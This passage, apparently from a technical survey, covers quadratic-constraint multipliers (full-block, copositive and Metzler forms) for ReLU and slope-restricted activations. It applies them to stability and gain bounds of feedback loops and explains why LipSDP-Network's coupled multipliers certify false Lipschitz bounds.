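This inequality excludes no pair (v, w) that the two sector inequalities allow, since different functions can produce all of those pairs. Its benefit is that it remedies the other source of looseness, the restriction to weighted sums. Take the claim −2w₁w₂ ≤ ρ(v₁ − v₂)². The version with coefficient 4 proves it with ρ = 1/2, the smallest true value. A diagonal multiplier with weights t₁ and t₂ proves it for no ρ at all. Such a proof needs

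ρ(v₁ − v₂)² + 2w₁w₂ − 2t₁w₁(v₁ − w₁) − 2t₂w₂(v₂ − w₂) ≥ 0

for all v and w, whether or not an activation function links them. For v = (k, k), w = (1, 1) and a large k, the left side is negative unless both weights are zero. With zero weights, v = (k, k) and w = (1, −1) give −2.

If the neurons do share a slope-restricted φ, the pair inequality already implies the stronger version. With s = v − w as before,

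(v₁ − v₂)² + 4w₁w₂ = 2(w₁ − w₂)(s₁ − s₂) + (s₁ − s₂)² + (w₁ + w₂)²,

and the first term on the right is non-negative by the pair inequality. For different functions that term can be negative, yet the total never is. Off-diagonal entries in a multiplier are therefore no evidence that a certificate has made use of the shared activation.

Different functions can arise even in a network that uses ReLU throughout. Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues (2021), in *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities*, study a network in a feedback loop and measure all signals from a steady state. If neuron i has pre-activation v*_i in that state, its shifted activation is

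φ̃_i(x) = φ(x + v*_i) − φ(v*_i).

With biases, the v*_i generally differ, so the shifted functions differ too. For ReLU and v* = (1, −1), they are φ̃₁(x) = max(−1, x) and φ̃₂(x) = max(0, x − 1). The shifted inputs (0.5, 1) give the outputs (0.5, 0), which make the left side of the pair inequality −0.5, so the inequality fails. Pauli and colleagues therefore use repeated-function constraints only for networks without biases whose steady state is at zero, and otherwise use full-block multipliers and separate constraints for each neuron. Subtracting two inputs to the same network, as a Lipschitz bound requires, has a similar effect.

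Applying the pair inequality to the unshifted values does not help in a stability proof. At the steady state above, w = (1, 0) and s = (0, −1), so the pair product is 1. The LMI requires the stored energy, its change and the weighted constraints to sum to at most zero. The stored energy and its change are both zero at this steady state, so the weight on this pair must be zero.

Full-block multipliers still apply and can use a separate sector for each neuron. If both shifted inputs stay in [−2, 2], the ratio φ̃₁(x)/x lies in [0.5, 1] and φ̃₂(x)/x lies in [0, 0.5]. The corners of the vertex test are then the combinations of these limits. Since δ₁δ₂ is now at most 0.5, the coefficient of w₁w₂ in the example can rise from 4 to 8.

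### The complete set in finitely many conditions

Pólya's tests cover the whole full-block class only in the limit. Biertümpfel and colleagues describe the class exactly with finitely many conditions. They use the fact that any pair (v_i, w_i) in the sector is a difference between two points on the graph of ReLU. For v_i ≥ 0, the inputs w_i and w_i − v_i give outputs w_i and 0, so the inputs differ by v_i and the outputs by w_i. For v_i < 0, the inputs v_i − w_i and −w_i give the same differences. The valid constraints on differences of ReLU values are therefore exactly the full-block multipliers.

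The new result extends the method that Vahedi Noori and colleagues used to characterise the constraints on such differences. Once the signs of the two ReLU inputs are fixed for every neuron, v and w depend linearly on the 2n absolute values of those inputs, and the quadratic constraint becomes a quadratic form in 2n non-negative numbers. The constraint holds for that choice of signs exactly when the matrix of the form is copositive, meaning that the form is non-negative on all vectors with non-negative entries. The 4ⁿ choices of signs give 4ⁿ copositivity conditions on 2n × 2n matrices.

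Most of these conditions are redundant. In the sector, w_i and s_i never have opposite signs, so w = Dp and v = D(p + q), where D is a diagonal matrix of signs and p and q have non-negative entries. It is enough that

[D, D; D, 0]ᵀ M [D, D; D, 0]

be copositive for all D. Since D and −D give the same matrix, 2ⁿ⁻¹ conditions remain, which for three neurons means 4 instead of 64.

Checking copositivity is co-NP-complete in general. The usual substitute, which an SDP can handle, requires the matrix to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and one with non-negative entries. This condition is sufficient for copositivity, and for matrices up to size 4 × 4 it is also necessary. The matrices here have size 2n × 2n for n neurons, so the substitute is guaranteed to be exact only for one or two neurons. The paper gives the limit as four neurons, apparently because it applies the size limit to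 n instead of 2n. Its printed formulas also interchange the centre and the half-width of the sector [α, β], so they need care when α ≠ 0.

Biertümpfel and colleagues compare three multiplier classes on a feedback loop with three states and three neurons. The gain bounds below are for the sector [0, 1], and the next column gives the largest β for which each class certifies stability with the sector [0, β].

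| Multipliers | Gain bound | Largest β | Solving time for the gain bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 11.49 | 1.17 | 0.135 s |
| Vertex test with Z ≺ 0 | 7.844 | 1.30 | 0.163 s |
| Copositivity conditions | 6.050 | 1.34 | 0.336 s |

Coupling without a shared activation nearly halves the bound in this example. The copositivity conditions improve on the vertex test by 22.9%, although the paper's text gives 12.87%. With three neurons, the substitute for copositivity may not be exact, so 6.050 is a valid bound but may not be the best one the full-block class can give.

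Part of the last improvement may come from the version of the vertex test that Biertümpfel and colleagues use. They require the whole block Z to be negative definite, although non-positive diagonal entries would suffice. Their stability theorem also assumes that v(k) does not depend directly on w(k), but in this loop it does. Under that assumption, the vertex test would be exact and the copositivity conditions could not improve on it.

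### Adding both kinds of coupling

For neurons that do share a slope-restricted activation, the two kinds of constraint can be added:

M = [X, Y; Yᵀ, Z] + [0, Qᵀ; Q, −(Q + Qᵀ)].

The first matrix comes from the full-block class and the second from a doubly hyperdominant Q, or a doubly dominant one if φ is odd. The solver chooses all the blocks together in one LMI. Fetzer recommends using both kinds together because the coupled Q does not replace the full-block term and the extra computation is small. The sector and the slope limits can differ, and if the sector is narrower, only the first matrix can use that information.

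The examples in the thesis use the vertex test with negative diagonal entries of Z. In one, with four neurons in the sector [0, β], the full-block multiplier keeps the gain bound finite up to a much larger β than the diagonal multiplier does, even if the neurons don't share an activation.

Another example isolates the effect of sharing, using three neurons with the same odd function, whose slope lies in [0,1]. The full-block multiplier alone cannot certify stability, but adding a doubly dominant Q gives a gain bound of 25.0. The certificate depends on the off-diagonal entries of Q, since the full-block class already contains the diagonal multipliers and a diagonal Q would not have helped. Adding constraints that also compare values at different times reduces the bound to 7.55, close to the linear part's gain of 7.52.

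Time-dependent constraints can matter more than coupling. For three versions of a system with two saturations, Fetzer reports these gain bounds:

| Constraints | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-block, each time separately | 170.15 | 38.96 | none |
| Diagonal, with time-dependent terms | 8.47 | 8.47 | 9.81 |
| Full-block and coupled Q, with time-dependent terms | 6.86 | 7.02 | 9.43 |

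With time-dependent terms already present, the two kinds of coupling together lower the bound by 19%, 17% and 4%. The comparison does not show how much each kind contributes.

Two discrete-time examples in the thesis come closer to doing so. The first concerns the largest slope limit at which a loop with two neurons is guaranteed to be stable. Time-dependent diagonal multipliers, which allow the functions to differ, prove stability up to 3.808. If the functions are the same, coupled multipliers prove it up to 3.85, beyond which even a linear function can make the loop unstable. Sharing could therefore raise the proven limit by at most about 1% in this example.

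The two neurons in the second example have different activation functions, so no improvement can come from a shared activation. A full-block multiplier that covers both the values and their changes from one step to the next lowers the gain bound from 148.43 to 95.23 when the time-dependent terms reach one step forward and back, and from 82.08 to 66.58 when they reach four.

Even the sum of the two classes need not contain every valid constraint for a shared slope-restricted function. *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails* (2026) proves that doubly hyperdominant multipliers are conservative for similarly ordered, unbiased lists, and uses copositive matrices to describe the full-block multipliers for such lists. Sorting the neurons together with the imaginary neuron at zero gives a complete description. Once the order is fixed, w and s are both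 sums of non-negative steps, so each order gives one copositivity condition. But n neurons give (n + 1)! orders, which is 24 for three neurons and about 40 million for ten.

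## Stronger multipliers for ReLU

A certificate built on slope restriction has to hold for every slope-restricted function at once. Restricting attention to ReLU allows tighter certificates, because three simple conditions determine ReLU completely. For each neuron,

w_i ≥ 0, w_i ≥ v_i and w_i (w_i − v_i) = 0.

The equality leaves only the values 0 and v_i for w_i, and the inequalities select the larger of the two.

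Let r = w − v, so that r_i = max(0, −v_i) and r = −s, where s is the vector from the previous sections. The conditions become w ≥ 0, r ≥ 0 and w_i r_i = 0. Thus v = w − r splits each pre-activation into a positive part w_i and a negative part r_i, at least one of which is zero.

### Products of non-negative quantities

The inequalities w_i ≥ 0 and r_i ≥ 0 are linear, while a quadratic constraint contains only terms of degree two. Multiplying the inequalities in pairs gets around this. For any two neurons i and j,

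w_i w_j ≥ 0, r_i r_j ≥ 0 and w_i r_j ≥ 0.

A ReLU with input x and output y satisfies the quadratic equality y(y − x) = 0. Because the left side is always zero, its weight can have either sign, so the diagonal multiplier [0, T; T, −2T] is valid for every diagonal T, including those with negative entries.

Ebihara and colleagues added the non-negativity of w and r to this framework using what they call copositive multipliers. In *Strengthened circle and Popov criteria* (2023), Richardson, Turner and Gunn derived quadratic constraints for continuous-time loops from the same properties of ReLU. Vahedi Noori and colleagues adapted those constraints to discrete time.

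The pair inequality for slope-restricted functions is a special case. Since w_i r_i = 0 for ReLU, it reduces to

w_i r_j + w_j r_i ≥ 0,

which is the sum of two products. The new constraints make each of the two available separately, and they add the products w_i w_j and r_i r_j, which slope restriction does not imply.

The network f(x) = φ(x) − φ(−x) shows the benefit. With ReLU, f(x) = x. The identity function also has slope in [0,1], and with it f(x) = 2x, so neither doubly hyperdominant nor full-block multipliers can prove a bound below 2|x|. For ReLU, let δ = w₁ − w₂ = f(x). The two equalities are w₁(x − w₁) = 0 and w₂(−x − w₂) = 0. Adding them gives δx = w₁² + w₂² = δ² + 2w₁w₂, and therefore

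δ(x − δ) = 2w₁w₂ ≥ 0.

This is again the sector inequality of a single neuron, so |f(x)| ≤ |x|, which is exact.

The product w₁w₂ is essential here because only products of the form w_i w_j can exclude the identity function. That function has r = 0, so it satisfies every constraint in which each term contains an entry of r, whatever the weights. Similarly, the zero function has w = 0, so only products of the form r_i r_j can exclude it.

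The two neurons don't need to share an activation function for the products to hold. Each neuron's function only has to be at least 0 and at least v, so one neuron could use ReLU and the other softplus, log(1 + e^v). The equality distinguishes ReLU from the other functions that meet this condition. Both functions must also have the same orientation. If the second neuron applied −φ(−v), its output would never be positive, and w₁w₂ ≥ 0 would fail. The products also fail for Lipschitz bounds, which use the differences between a neuron's values at two inputs, because a difference of non-negative numbers can have either sign.

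### The Metzler form

Collect the weights of the products r_i r_j in a symmetric matrix Q₂ and those of w_i w_j in a symmetric matrix Q₃, both with non-negative entries. Let a third matrix Q̃ hold the weights of the mixed products w_i r_j. The sum of all the constraints is

rᵀQ₂r + wᵀQ₃w + 2wᵀQ̃r ≥ 0.

The off-diagonal entries of Q̃ have to be non-negative. Its diagonal entries multiply w_i r_i = 0 and can take any value, so Q̃ is a Metzler matrix. Substituting r = w − v gives the multiplier in the form in which Vahedi Noori and colleagues state it:

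M = [Q₂, −Q̃ᵀ − Q₂; −Q̃ − Q₂, Q₂ + Q₃ + Q̃ + Q̃ᵀ].

Its upper-left block is Q₂, which the doubly hyperdominant form sets to zero.

Now set Q₂ = Q₃ = 0 and write Q = −Q̃. What remains is the familiar expression

wᵀQ(v − w) = −Σ_{i≠j} Q_ij w_i r_j.

The earlier direct proof for ReLU showed that this expression is non-negative whenever the off-diagonal entries of Q are non-positive, whatever the row and column sums. For example, the first row of Q = [0, −1; 0, 0] sums to −1. This Q gives the valid inequality w₁r₂ ≥ 0 for ReLU, but w₁r₂ equals −1 for φ(v) = max(0, v − 1) and v = (2, 1).

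This means that a program for ReLU layers can omit the doubly hyperdominant matrix behind the coupled multipliers of the earlier sections without weakening any certificate. Write such a matrix as Q = D − P, where D is its diagonal and P has non-negative entries. D is already available as a weight on the equalities, and P as a set of weights on the mixed products. In their paper on the complete set, Vahedi Noori and colleagues conclude that adding doubly hyperdominant multipliers to the equalities and products leaves the class unchanged. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* had already proved that the product class contains both the doubly hyperdominant multipliers and those of Fazlyab and colleagues.

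ReLU has a further property that looks as if it should help. It is positively homogeneous, which means that φ(βv) = βφ(v) for every β ≥ 0. Scaling v_i and w_i by a separate factor Λ_ii ≥ 0 for each neuron therefore produces another valid input-output pair. If M is a valid multiplier, so is

[Λ, 0; 0, Λ] M [Λ, 0; 0, Λ].

Scaling enlarges the doubly hyperdominant class. With Λ = diag(1, 2), the matrix [1, −1; −1, 1] becomes [1, −2; −2, 4], which is outside the class because its first row sums to −1. But scaling does not change the signs of the entries, so it turns a multiplier of the Metzler form into another of that form. Vahedi Noori and colleagues point out that homogeneity adds nothing once all the products are present.

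Because ReLU is homogeneous, multiplying the starting state of a feedback loop without biases by a positive number multiplies the whole trajectory by that number. So if all trajectories that start close to the origin converge to it, all the others do too. *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation* (Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that local and global stability are equivalent for such loops.

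### Copositive multipliers

Stack the two non-negative vectors into z = (r, w), which has 2n entries. Every copositive matrix K then gives a valid constraint, zᵀKz ≥ 0. In terms of v and w, the multiplier of Ebihara and colleagues is

M = [−I, I; 0, I]ᵀ K [−I, I; 0, I], with K copositive.

Matrices with non-negative entries are copositive, and they give the weighted sums of products. Positive semidefinite matrices are also copositive, but they contribute only inequalities that hold for all v and w, even when no activation function links them. At every size from 5 × 5 up, some copositive matrices are not the sum of a non-negative matrix and a positive semidefinite one, so a copositive K can express more than the products do.

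Ebihara and colleagues tested their multipliers on a recurrent network with six ReLUs, varying two of its 36 recurrent weights over wide ranges. Adding copositive multipliers to the combination of full-block and doubly hyperdominant ones certified stability for more pairs of values for these weights. In this combination the doubly hyperdominant part was redundant, because the full-block part already supplies the sector inequalities with positive weights and the products supply the rest.

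For one pair of weights, a test using both the full-block and doubly hyperdominant multipliers failed to prove stability, but a much simpler test succeeded. The simpler test combined the products w_i w_j with the fact that ReLU never increases the size of a neuron's signal, w_i² ≤ v_i². The first test also used this inequality, so the products must account for the difference. Over the whole range of weights, though, the first test proved stability far more often than the simpler one.

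### One condition for each sign pattern

Sector, pair and product constraints each come from a known property of the activation function. Vahedi Noori and colleagues instead describe every quadratic constraint that ReLU satisfies.

Once we know which pre-activations are negative, ReLU is a linear map. Let D be the diagonal matrix with D_ii = 1 if v_i ≥ 0 and D_ii = −1 otherwise, and let p be the vector of absolute values |v_i|. Then v = Dp and w = ½(I + D)p, so the quadratic form becomes

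[v; w]ᵀ M [v; w] = pᵀM_D p, where M_D = [D; ½(I + D)]ᵀ M [D; ½(I + D)].

By the theorem, the complete set of valid multipliers for ReLU consists of every M for which M_D is copositive for all 2ⁿ sign matrices D.

To prove this, first suppose that every M_D is copositive. Any v can be written as Dp, where D is a sign pattern of v and p is non-negative, so the quadratic form equals pᵀM_D p ≥ 0. Now suppose that some M_D is not copositive, so that pᵀM_D p < 0 for some non-negative p. For the input v = Dp, the ReLU layer outputs exactly ½(I + D)p, so an actual input-output pair of the layer violates the constraint.

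For a single neuron with M = [X, Y; Y, Z], the two conditions are X ≥ 0, from negative inputs, and X + 2Y + Z ≥ 0, from positive ones. For a whole layer they resemble the vertex test for full-block multipliers. With C = ½(I + D),

M_D = D(X + YC + CYᵀ + CZC)D.

The vertex test requires the matrix in brackets to be positive semidefinite, so the form has to be non-negative for all v. For ReLU, it only has to be non-negative for those v whose signs match the corner C. The complete set also needs no condition on the diagonal of Z, because a ReLU's gain w_i/v_i is always 0 or 1.

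### Which functions satisfy every constraint

Even a complete set of quadratic constraints admits at least one function other than ReLU. A quadratic form takes the same value at (v, w) and (−v, −w), so no such constraint can distinguish ReLU from its flipped version −φ(−v), which equals min(0, v).

No other output is possible for a given v. The equalities mean that each neuron either passes its input on, with w_i = v_i and r_i = 0, or blocks it, with w_i = 0 and r_i = −v_i. If v_i ≠ 0, exactly one of w_i and r_i is therefore nonzero. The product constraints ensure that these nonzero values have the same sign for any two neurons. If they are all positive, then w ≥ 0 and r ≥ 0, so w is the ReLU output. If they are all negative, w is the output of the flipped ReLU.

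Vahedi Noori and colleagues state this as a theorem about functions, that only ReLU and flipped ReLU satisfy all the constraints. That version needs two unstated assumptions, that there are at least two neurons and that the function acts on each coordinate separately. If either fails, the function can match ReLU at some inputs and flipped ReLU at others. With a single neuron, for example, the identity function satisfies every constraint because it equals ReLU for positive inputs and flipped ReLU for negative ones.

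In a feedback loop without biases, replacing ReLU by its flipped version only reverses the sign of every signal, so stability and gain don't change. In a network with biases, the two functions can behave differently, but the LMI then contains a constant entry 1. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* therefore takes products among the entries of (1, r, w). Multiplying w_i and r_i by the constant adds the linear inequalities w_i ≥ 0 and r_i ≥ 0 to the certificate, and these exclude the flipped ReLU.

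### Making copositivity tractable

The product class and the complete set are similar in that both leave the coefficient of w_i r_i free. The quadratic form of any multiplier can be written as zᵀKz with z = (r, w). A sign pattern sets either r_i or w_i to zero for every neuron, so M_D is the part of K that belongs to the remaining n entries of z. The coefficient of w_i r_i therefore does not appear in any M_D, and the complete set does not constrain it. In the product class, the equality can change this coefficient arbitrarily.

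These n free coefficients can always take values that make the whole of K copositive. Let a and b be the coefficients of r_i² and w_i², and let 2√(ab) be the coefficient of r_i w_i. The quadratic terms in r_i and w_i then add up to (√a r_i + √b w_i)². With all other entries of z fixed, the form is linear along any segment on which √a r_i + √b w_i is constant, so its smallest value on the segment lies at one end, where r_i or w_i is zero. There the form is non-negative because M is valid. If a is zero, the form is linear in r_i and never decreases as r_i grows, so r_i = 0 gives the smallest value. The case b = 0 is the same with w_i. Treating the neurons one after another makes the whole matrix copositive.

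So with exact copositivity, the equalities and copositive multipliers together form the complete set. Vahedi Noori and colleagues conclude from a numerical example that this combined class is strictly smaller than the complete set, but their computation replaces copositivity with the substitute from the previous section, a positive semidefinite matrix plus one with non-negative entries. The difference they observe comes from applying this substitute to matrices of different sizes.

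The substitute is guaranteed to be exact only for matrices up to size 4 × 4. This limits the guarantee to at most two neurons in the product class, where K is 2n × 2n, and at most four in the complete set, where the matrices M_D are n × n.

In the product class, the semidefinite part of the substitute only makes the LMI harder to satisfy, so it can be dropped, leaving the Metzler form. In the complete set, each sign pattern can have its own semidefinite part, and this extra freedom can tighten a certificate.

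A constraint on three ReLUs shows the difference:

w₁² + r₁² + w₂² + r₂² + w₃² + 2(w₁r₂ + r₁w₃ + w₂w₃) − 2(w₁w₂ + r₁w₂ + r₁r₂ + r₂w₃ + w₁w₃) ≥ 0.

It comes from a 5 × 5 copositive matrix, due to the mathematician Alfred Horn, that is not a sum of the two kinds. The left side simplifies differently in each case:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Left side |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | (w₁ − w₂ − w₃)² |
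| Inactive | Active | (r₁ − w₂ + w₃)² + 4w₂w₃ |
| Active | Inactive | (w₁ + r₂ − w₃)² |
| Inactive | Inactive | (r₁ − r₂ + w₃)² |

All four expressions are non-negative, whether or not neuron 3 is active. The complete set with the substitute proves the inequality, since each case needs only a square and a product. The Metzler form cannot prove it, because the same square would have to work in every case. The best lower bound it gives for the left side is −κ(‖w‖² + ‖r‖²), with κ = √5 − 2 ≈ 0.24.

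The number of conditions needed for the complete set doubles with each additional neuron. Ebihara and colleagues mention an alternative, a sequence of SDPs that approximate copositivity more and more closely. Applying this sequence to the single matrix K would avoid the 2ⁿ separate conditions, but these SDPs also grow very quickly.

### A loop with four ReLUs

The numerical example is a feedback loop with four states and four ReLUs. Vahedi Noori and colleagues adapted it from an earlier control example by lifting, which means stacking several time steps into one. The parameter α scales the ReLUs' effect on the rest of the loop. At α = 0 the loop is linear and has a gain of 39.8. As α grows, the bounds on the gain rise, and eventually the LMI has no solution.

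| Multipliers | Stability proved up to | Time for 20 gain bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equalities and products | α ≈ 0.699 | 17.5 s |
| Complete set | α ≈ 1.10 | 22.1 s |

The complete set extends the proven range by 58%. It takes 26% longer on 20 values of α between 0 and 0.6, where it also gives smaller gain bounds. Adding doubly hyperdominant multipliers to the equalities and products did not noticeably change the curve, as expected from the theorem.

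With four neurons, the complete set consists of 16 conditions on 4 × 4 matrices, and the substitute is exact for matrices of that size. No other quadratic constraint on (v, w) could therefore raise the limit above 1.10. A stored energy that is not quadratic in the state might, since the LMI allows only quadratic ones. Vahedi Noori and colleagues do not report the value of α at which the loop becomes unstable, so it is unclear how much higher the limit could go.

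The comparison may also make the complete set look better than it is, because it uses the paper's only example of a gain bound, which has a special structure. The 2ⁿ conditions are too many to handle for networks of practical size, so the Metzler form is the realistic choice. Vahedi Noori and colleagues have since extended the ReLU constraints to products of values at different times.

### Leaky ReLU and MaxMin

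These results carry over directly to the leaky ReLU with slope a for negative inputs, where 0 < a < 1. It satisfies

w_i ≥ a v_i, w_i ≥ v_i and (w_i − a v_i)(w_i − v_i) = 0,

so w − av and w − v take over the roles of w and r. The complete set again consists of 2ⁿ copositivity conditions. Vahedi Noori and colleagues obtain them by writing the leaky ReLU as av + (1 − a)φ(v), where φ is ReLU, and transforming the multipliers accordingly.

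MaxMin is an activation function that sorts two pre-activations, so that its outputs are max(v₁, v₂) and min(v₁, v₂). Designers of networks with small Lipschitz constants use it because it preserves the length of gradients. It either leaves v unchanged or swaps the two entries. With R = [0, 1; 1, 0] for the swap, a multiplier M is valid exactly when

[I; I]ᵀ M [I; I] ⪰ 0 and [I; R]ᵀ M [I; R] ⪰ 0.

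The conditions here are ordinary LMIs, not copositivity conditions, so they need no substitute. Each of the two cases covers a half-plane, and for every v, either v or −v lies in it. A quadratic form has the same value at v and −v, so if it is non-negative on the half-plane, it is non-negative everywhere. The same argument works for Householder activations, which reflect v in a plane through the origin whenever v lies on one particular side. Vahedi Noori and colleagues conjecture that a similar description exists for layers that apply such functions to several groups of neurons.

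### Testing whether a bound is exact

An upper bound alone does not show how far it is above the true value. The product constraints sometimes make it possible to determine this gap from the dual of the SDP. Every SDP has a dual problem, which under mild conditions has the same optimal value.

*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* develops the test for a network with one hidden layer. The goal is to bound the largest change in the output when the input moves by at most ε from a given point. The unknown in the dual problem is a positive semidefinite matrix H that replaces zzᵀ, where z = (1, x, w) collects a constant, the input and the activations. In general, H does not correspond to a single input, but if the optimal H has rank one, then H = zzᵀ for some z. The dual constraints then require that the products of the entries of (1, r, w) are non-negative and that w_i r_i = 0,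 so w is the ReLU output for the input x in z. This input attains the bound, so the bound is exact.

The argument depends on the product constraints. Doubly hyperdominant multipliers give weaker dual constraints, and a rank-one H that satisfies them need not correspond to ReLU.

On a randomly generated network with six ReLUs and ε = 0.1, the bound was 0.1088. H had rank one, and the input extracted from it changed the output by exactly that amount. The second example was a handwritten-digit classifier with 500 ReLUs, too many for the SDP. But for a given image and ε = 0.1, most neurons cannot change sign, so each acts as a linear function or as zero. Replacing these neurons left 26 ReLUs without changing the network's output near that image. The bound of 0.1416 was again exact. It is below 0.1485, the change needed to switch the label, so no perturbation of length up to 0.1 alters the classification.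 The computation took 38 minutes for this image.

Nishinaka and colleagues apply the same idea to continuous-time feedback loops, where it can prove instability. If the stability LMI has no solution, its dual has one. If the dual solution has rank one, it gives a starting state h and the corresponding activations, for which the loop's velocity is λh with λ ≥ 0. By homogeneity, the state keeps the same direction, so the trajectory is e^(λt)h and does not converge to zero.

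The examples have two states and five ReLUs. In one, the Metzler form proves stability where doubly hyperdominant multipliers fail. In another, the dual solution has rank one and gives a trajectory that grows at a rate of λ ≈ 0.10. The trajectory from (1, 1) converges to the origin, so simulating the loop from a few starting points could easily have missed the instability.

A dual solution of higher rank is inconclusive. For such cases, Nishinaka and colleagues construct a sequence of larger dual problems with additional constraints. In one example, solving the third problem revealed an instability with λ ≈ 0.49. They have not proved that the sequence always succeeds. The method can only find trajectories that leave along a straight line or stand still, so it cannot detect a loop whose trajectories all spiral outwards.

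## Lipschitz bounds: why the coupled multipliers fail

The doubly hyperdominant constraints hold for the values that a layer takes at one input. A Lipschitz bound concerns two inputs x and x̃, so its certificate uses the differences dx = x − x̃, dv = v − ṽ and dw = w − w̃. The best-known method for such bounds originally used the same coupled multipliers for differences as for values, and some of the bounds it certified were false.

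### LipSDP and its three variants

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this method under the name LipSDP. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W¹φ(W⁰x + b⁰) + b¹, and an activation function with slope in [0,1], the condition is

[−ρI, W⁰ᵀT; TW⁰, W¹ᵀW¹ − 2T] ⪯ 0.

Multiplying by the vector (dx, dw) on both sides gives

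‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² + 2dwᵀT(dv − dw) ≤ ρ‖dx‖².

If the middle term is never negative, L = √ρ is a Lipschitz bound, and the solver minimizes ρ over T. The biases cancel in dv = W⁰dx, so they do not appear in the condition. For deeper networks, v and w stack the neurons of all hidden layers.

The three variants of LipSDP differ only in the choice of T:

- LipSDP-Network uses T = Σ_i λ_ii e_i e_iᵀ + Σ_{i<j} λ_ij (e_i − e_j)(e_i − e_j)ᵀ with non-negative weights. These are the symmetric doubly hyperdominant matrices, with one weight per neuron and one per pair.
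- LipSDP-Neuron keeps only the weights λ_ii, so T is diagonal.
- LipSDP-Layer uses a single weight for all the neurons of a layer.

Fazlyab and colleagues presented the first variant as the most accurate and the least scalable. The other two are sound because they use only each neuron's slope restriction separately.

### A network for which every bound passes

Pauli and colleagues refuted LipSDP-Network in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*. Their counterexample has one input, one output and two tanh neurons, with input weights (−1, −1), biases (−1, 1), output weights (−1, 1) and output bias −0.5. Since tanh is odd, the network computes

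f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

This function stays within 0.0843 of cos x between −π/2 and π/2. Its slope is 1/cosh²(x + 1) − 1/cosh²(x − 1), which at x = 1 equals 0.071 − 1 = −0.929. The steepest slope is about −0.933, near x = 1.06, so any Lipschitz bound must be at least 0.93.

Now take T = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ = [1, −1; −1, 1]. The two input weights are equal, so TW⁰ = 0. The output weights give W¹ᵀW¹ = [1, −1; −1, 1] = T, so the lower-right block W¹ᵀW¹ − 2T is −T. The condition becomes

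[−ρ, 0; 0, −T] ⪯ 0,

which holds for every ρ ≥ 0, because T has eigenvalues 0 and 2. LipSDP-Network therefore certifies every positive number as a Lipschitz bound for this network.

The pair inequality is the false one. Both pre-activations change by −dx, so dv₁ − dv₂ = 0 and the inequality reduces to −(dw₁ − dw₂)² ≥ 0. This holds only if both outputs change by the same amount, which would make f constant. But as x goes from 0 to 1, the first output falls from −0.762 to −0.964 and the second from 0.762 to 0.

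With the diagonal choice T = I and ρ = 1, every entry of the 3 × 3 matrix in the condition is −1. The matrix is therefore negative semidefinite, so L = 1 is a valid bound, about 7% above the steepest slope. No method that ignores the biases can prove a smaller bound. Replacing the biases (−1, 1) with (−b, b) leaves the LMI unchanged, but the slope at x = b is then 1/cosh²(2b) − 1, which approaches −1 as b grows.

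Pauli and colleagues also give a counterexample to the inequality itself, with two ReLUs and the same T. The pre-activations are v = (0, 1) and ṽ = (−1.5, 0), so w = (0, 1), w̃ = (0, 0), dv = (1.5, 1) and dw = (0, 1). The quadratic form is

2(dw₁ − dw₂)(dv₁ − dv₂ − (dw₁ − dw₂)) = 2 · (−1) · (0.5 + 1) = −3.

The paper prints −2, which is the value for ṽ = (−1, 0). Either number refutes the inequality, since only the sign matters.

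### The faulty step

The proof in the LipSDP paper starts from a correct lemma. If φ(0) = 0 and all neurons apply φ, the coupled constraint holds for the values v and w. To pass to differences, Fazlyab and colleagues fix ṽ and define for each neuron the shifted function

φ̃_i(d) = φ(ṽ_i + d) − φ(ṽ_i).

This function is zero at d = 0 and has slope in [0,1], as the lemma requires. The lemma also requires all neurons to share one function, and they don't here because φ̃_i depends on ṽ_i. The same problem arose for feedback loops with biases in the section on full-block multipliers, where shifting to a steady state gave each neuron its own function.

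In the ReLU counterexample, the shifted functions max(0, d − 1.5) and max(0, d) send the changes 1.5 and 1 to 0 and 1, respectively. No single non-decreasing function could do that, since the larger change produces the smaller output. The step is correct for two neurons with ṽ_i = ṽ_j, and always correct for a diagonal T.

One might hope that a weaker coupling, backed by large diagonal weights, would still be valid. It isn't. Take any matrix Q, symmetric or not, and two ReLU neurons i and j. Let neuron i be active at both inputs, so that dw_i = dv_i, and let neuron j be inactive at both, so that dw_j = 0. If nothing else changes, then

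2dwᵀQ(dv − dw) = 2Q_ij dv_i dv_j.

The two changes can have either sign, so the inequality fails for some pair of inputs unless Q_ij = 0. Diagonal entries cannot compensate for a nonzero Q_ij because none appears in the expression. For this kind of multiplier, the only doubly hyperdominant matrices that are valid for differences are therefore the non-negative diagonal ones. A valid coupling of differences needs another form of M, usually with a nonzero upper-left block.

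### Differences behave as if every neuron had its own function

The reason is a fact from the section on full-block multipliers: a single ReLU can already produce every difference that the slope restriction allows.

The starting point can differ from neuron to neuron, so the possible pairs of differences for a layer of n ReLUs are all the pairs with dw = Δdv, where Δ is any diagonal matrix with entries δ_i in [0,1]. No other pairs would be possible even if each neuron had a different activation function with slopes in [0,1]. The valid incremental constraints for repeated ReLU are therefore exactly the full-block multipliers, which don't require the neurons to share an activation function.

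Like the products w_i w_j ≥ 0, the equality w_i(v_i − w_i) = 0 therefore has no counterpart for differences.

For tanh, small differences give the same result. The slope of tanh takes every value in (0,1]. Choose ṽ_i where the slope is δ_i, and change each pre-activation by εd_i. For small ε, the outputs change by approximately εδ_i d_i. Inserting these changes into the quadratic form, dividing by ε² and letting ε tend to zero gives

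[d; Δd]ᵀ M [d; Δd] ≥ 0

for every d and every Δ with entries in (0,1]. By continuity, it also holds when some entries are zero. M is therefore a full-block multiplier, and all full-block multipliers are valid for tanh. The argument works for every smooth activation function, with its own range of slopes in place of [0,1].

Fazlyab and colleagues use the slope range [0,1] for the sigmoid as well, but Pauli and colleagues note that the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. Each hidden layer of sigmoids then contributes a factor of 1/4, so correcting the upper limit divides the bound by 4 for one hidden layer and by 64 for three, even without coupling.

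### The best bound that ignores the biases

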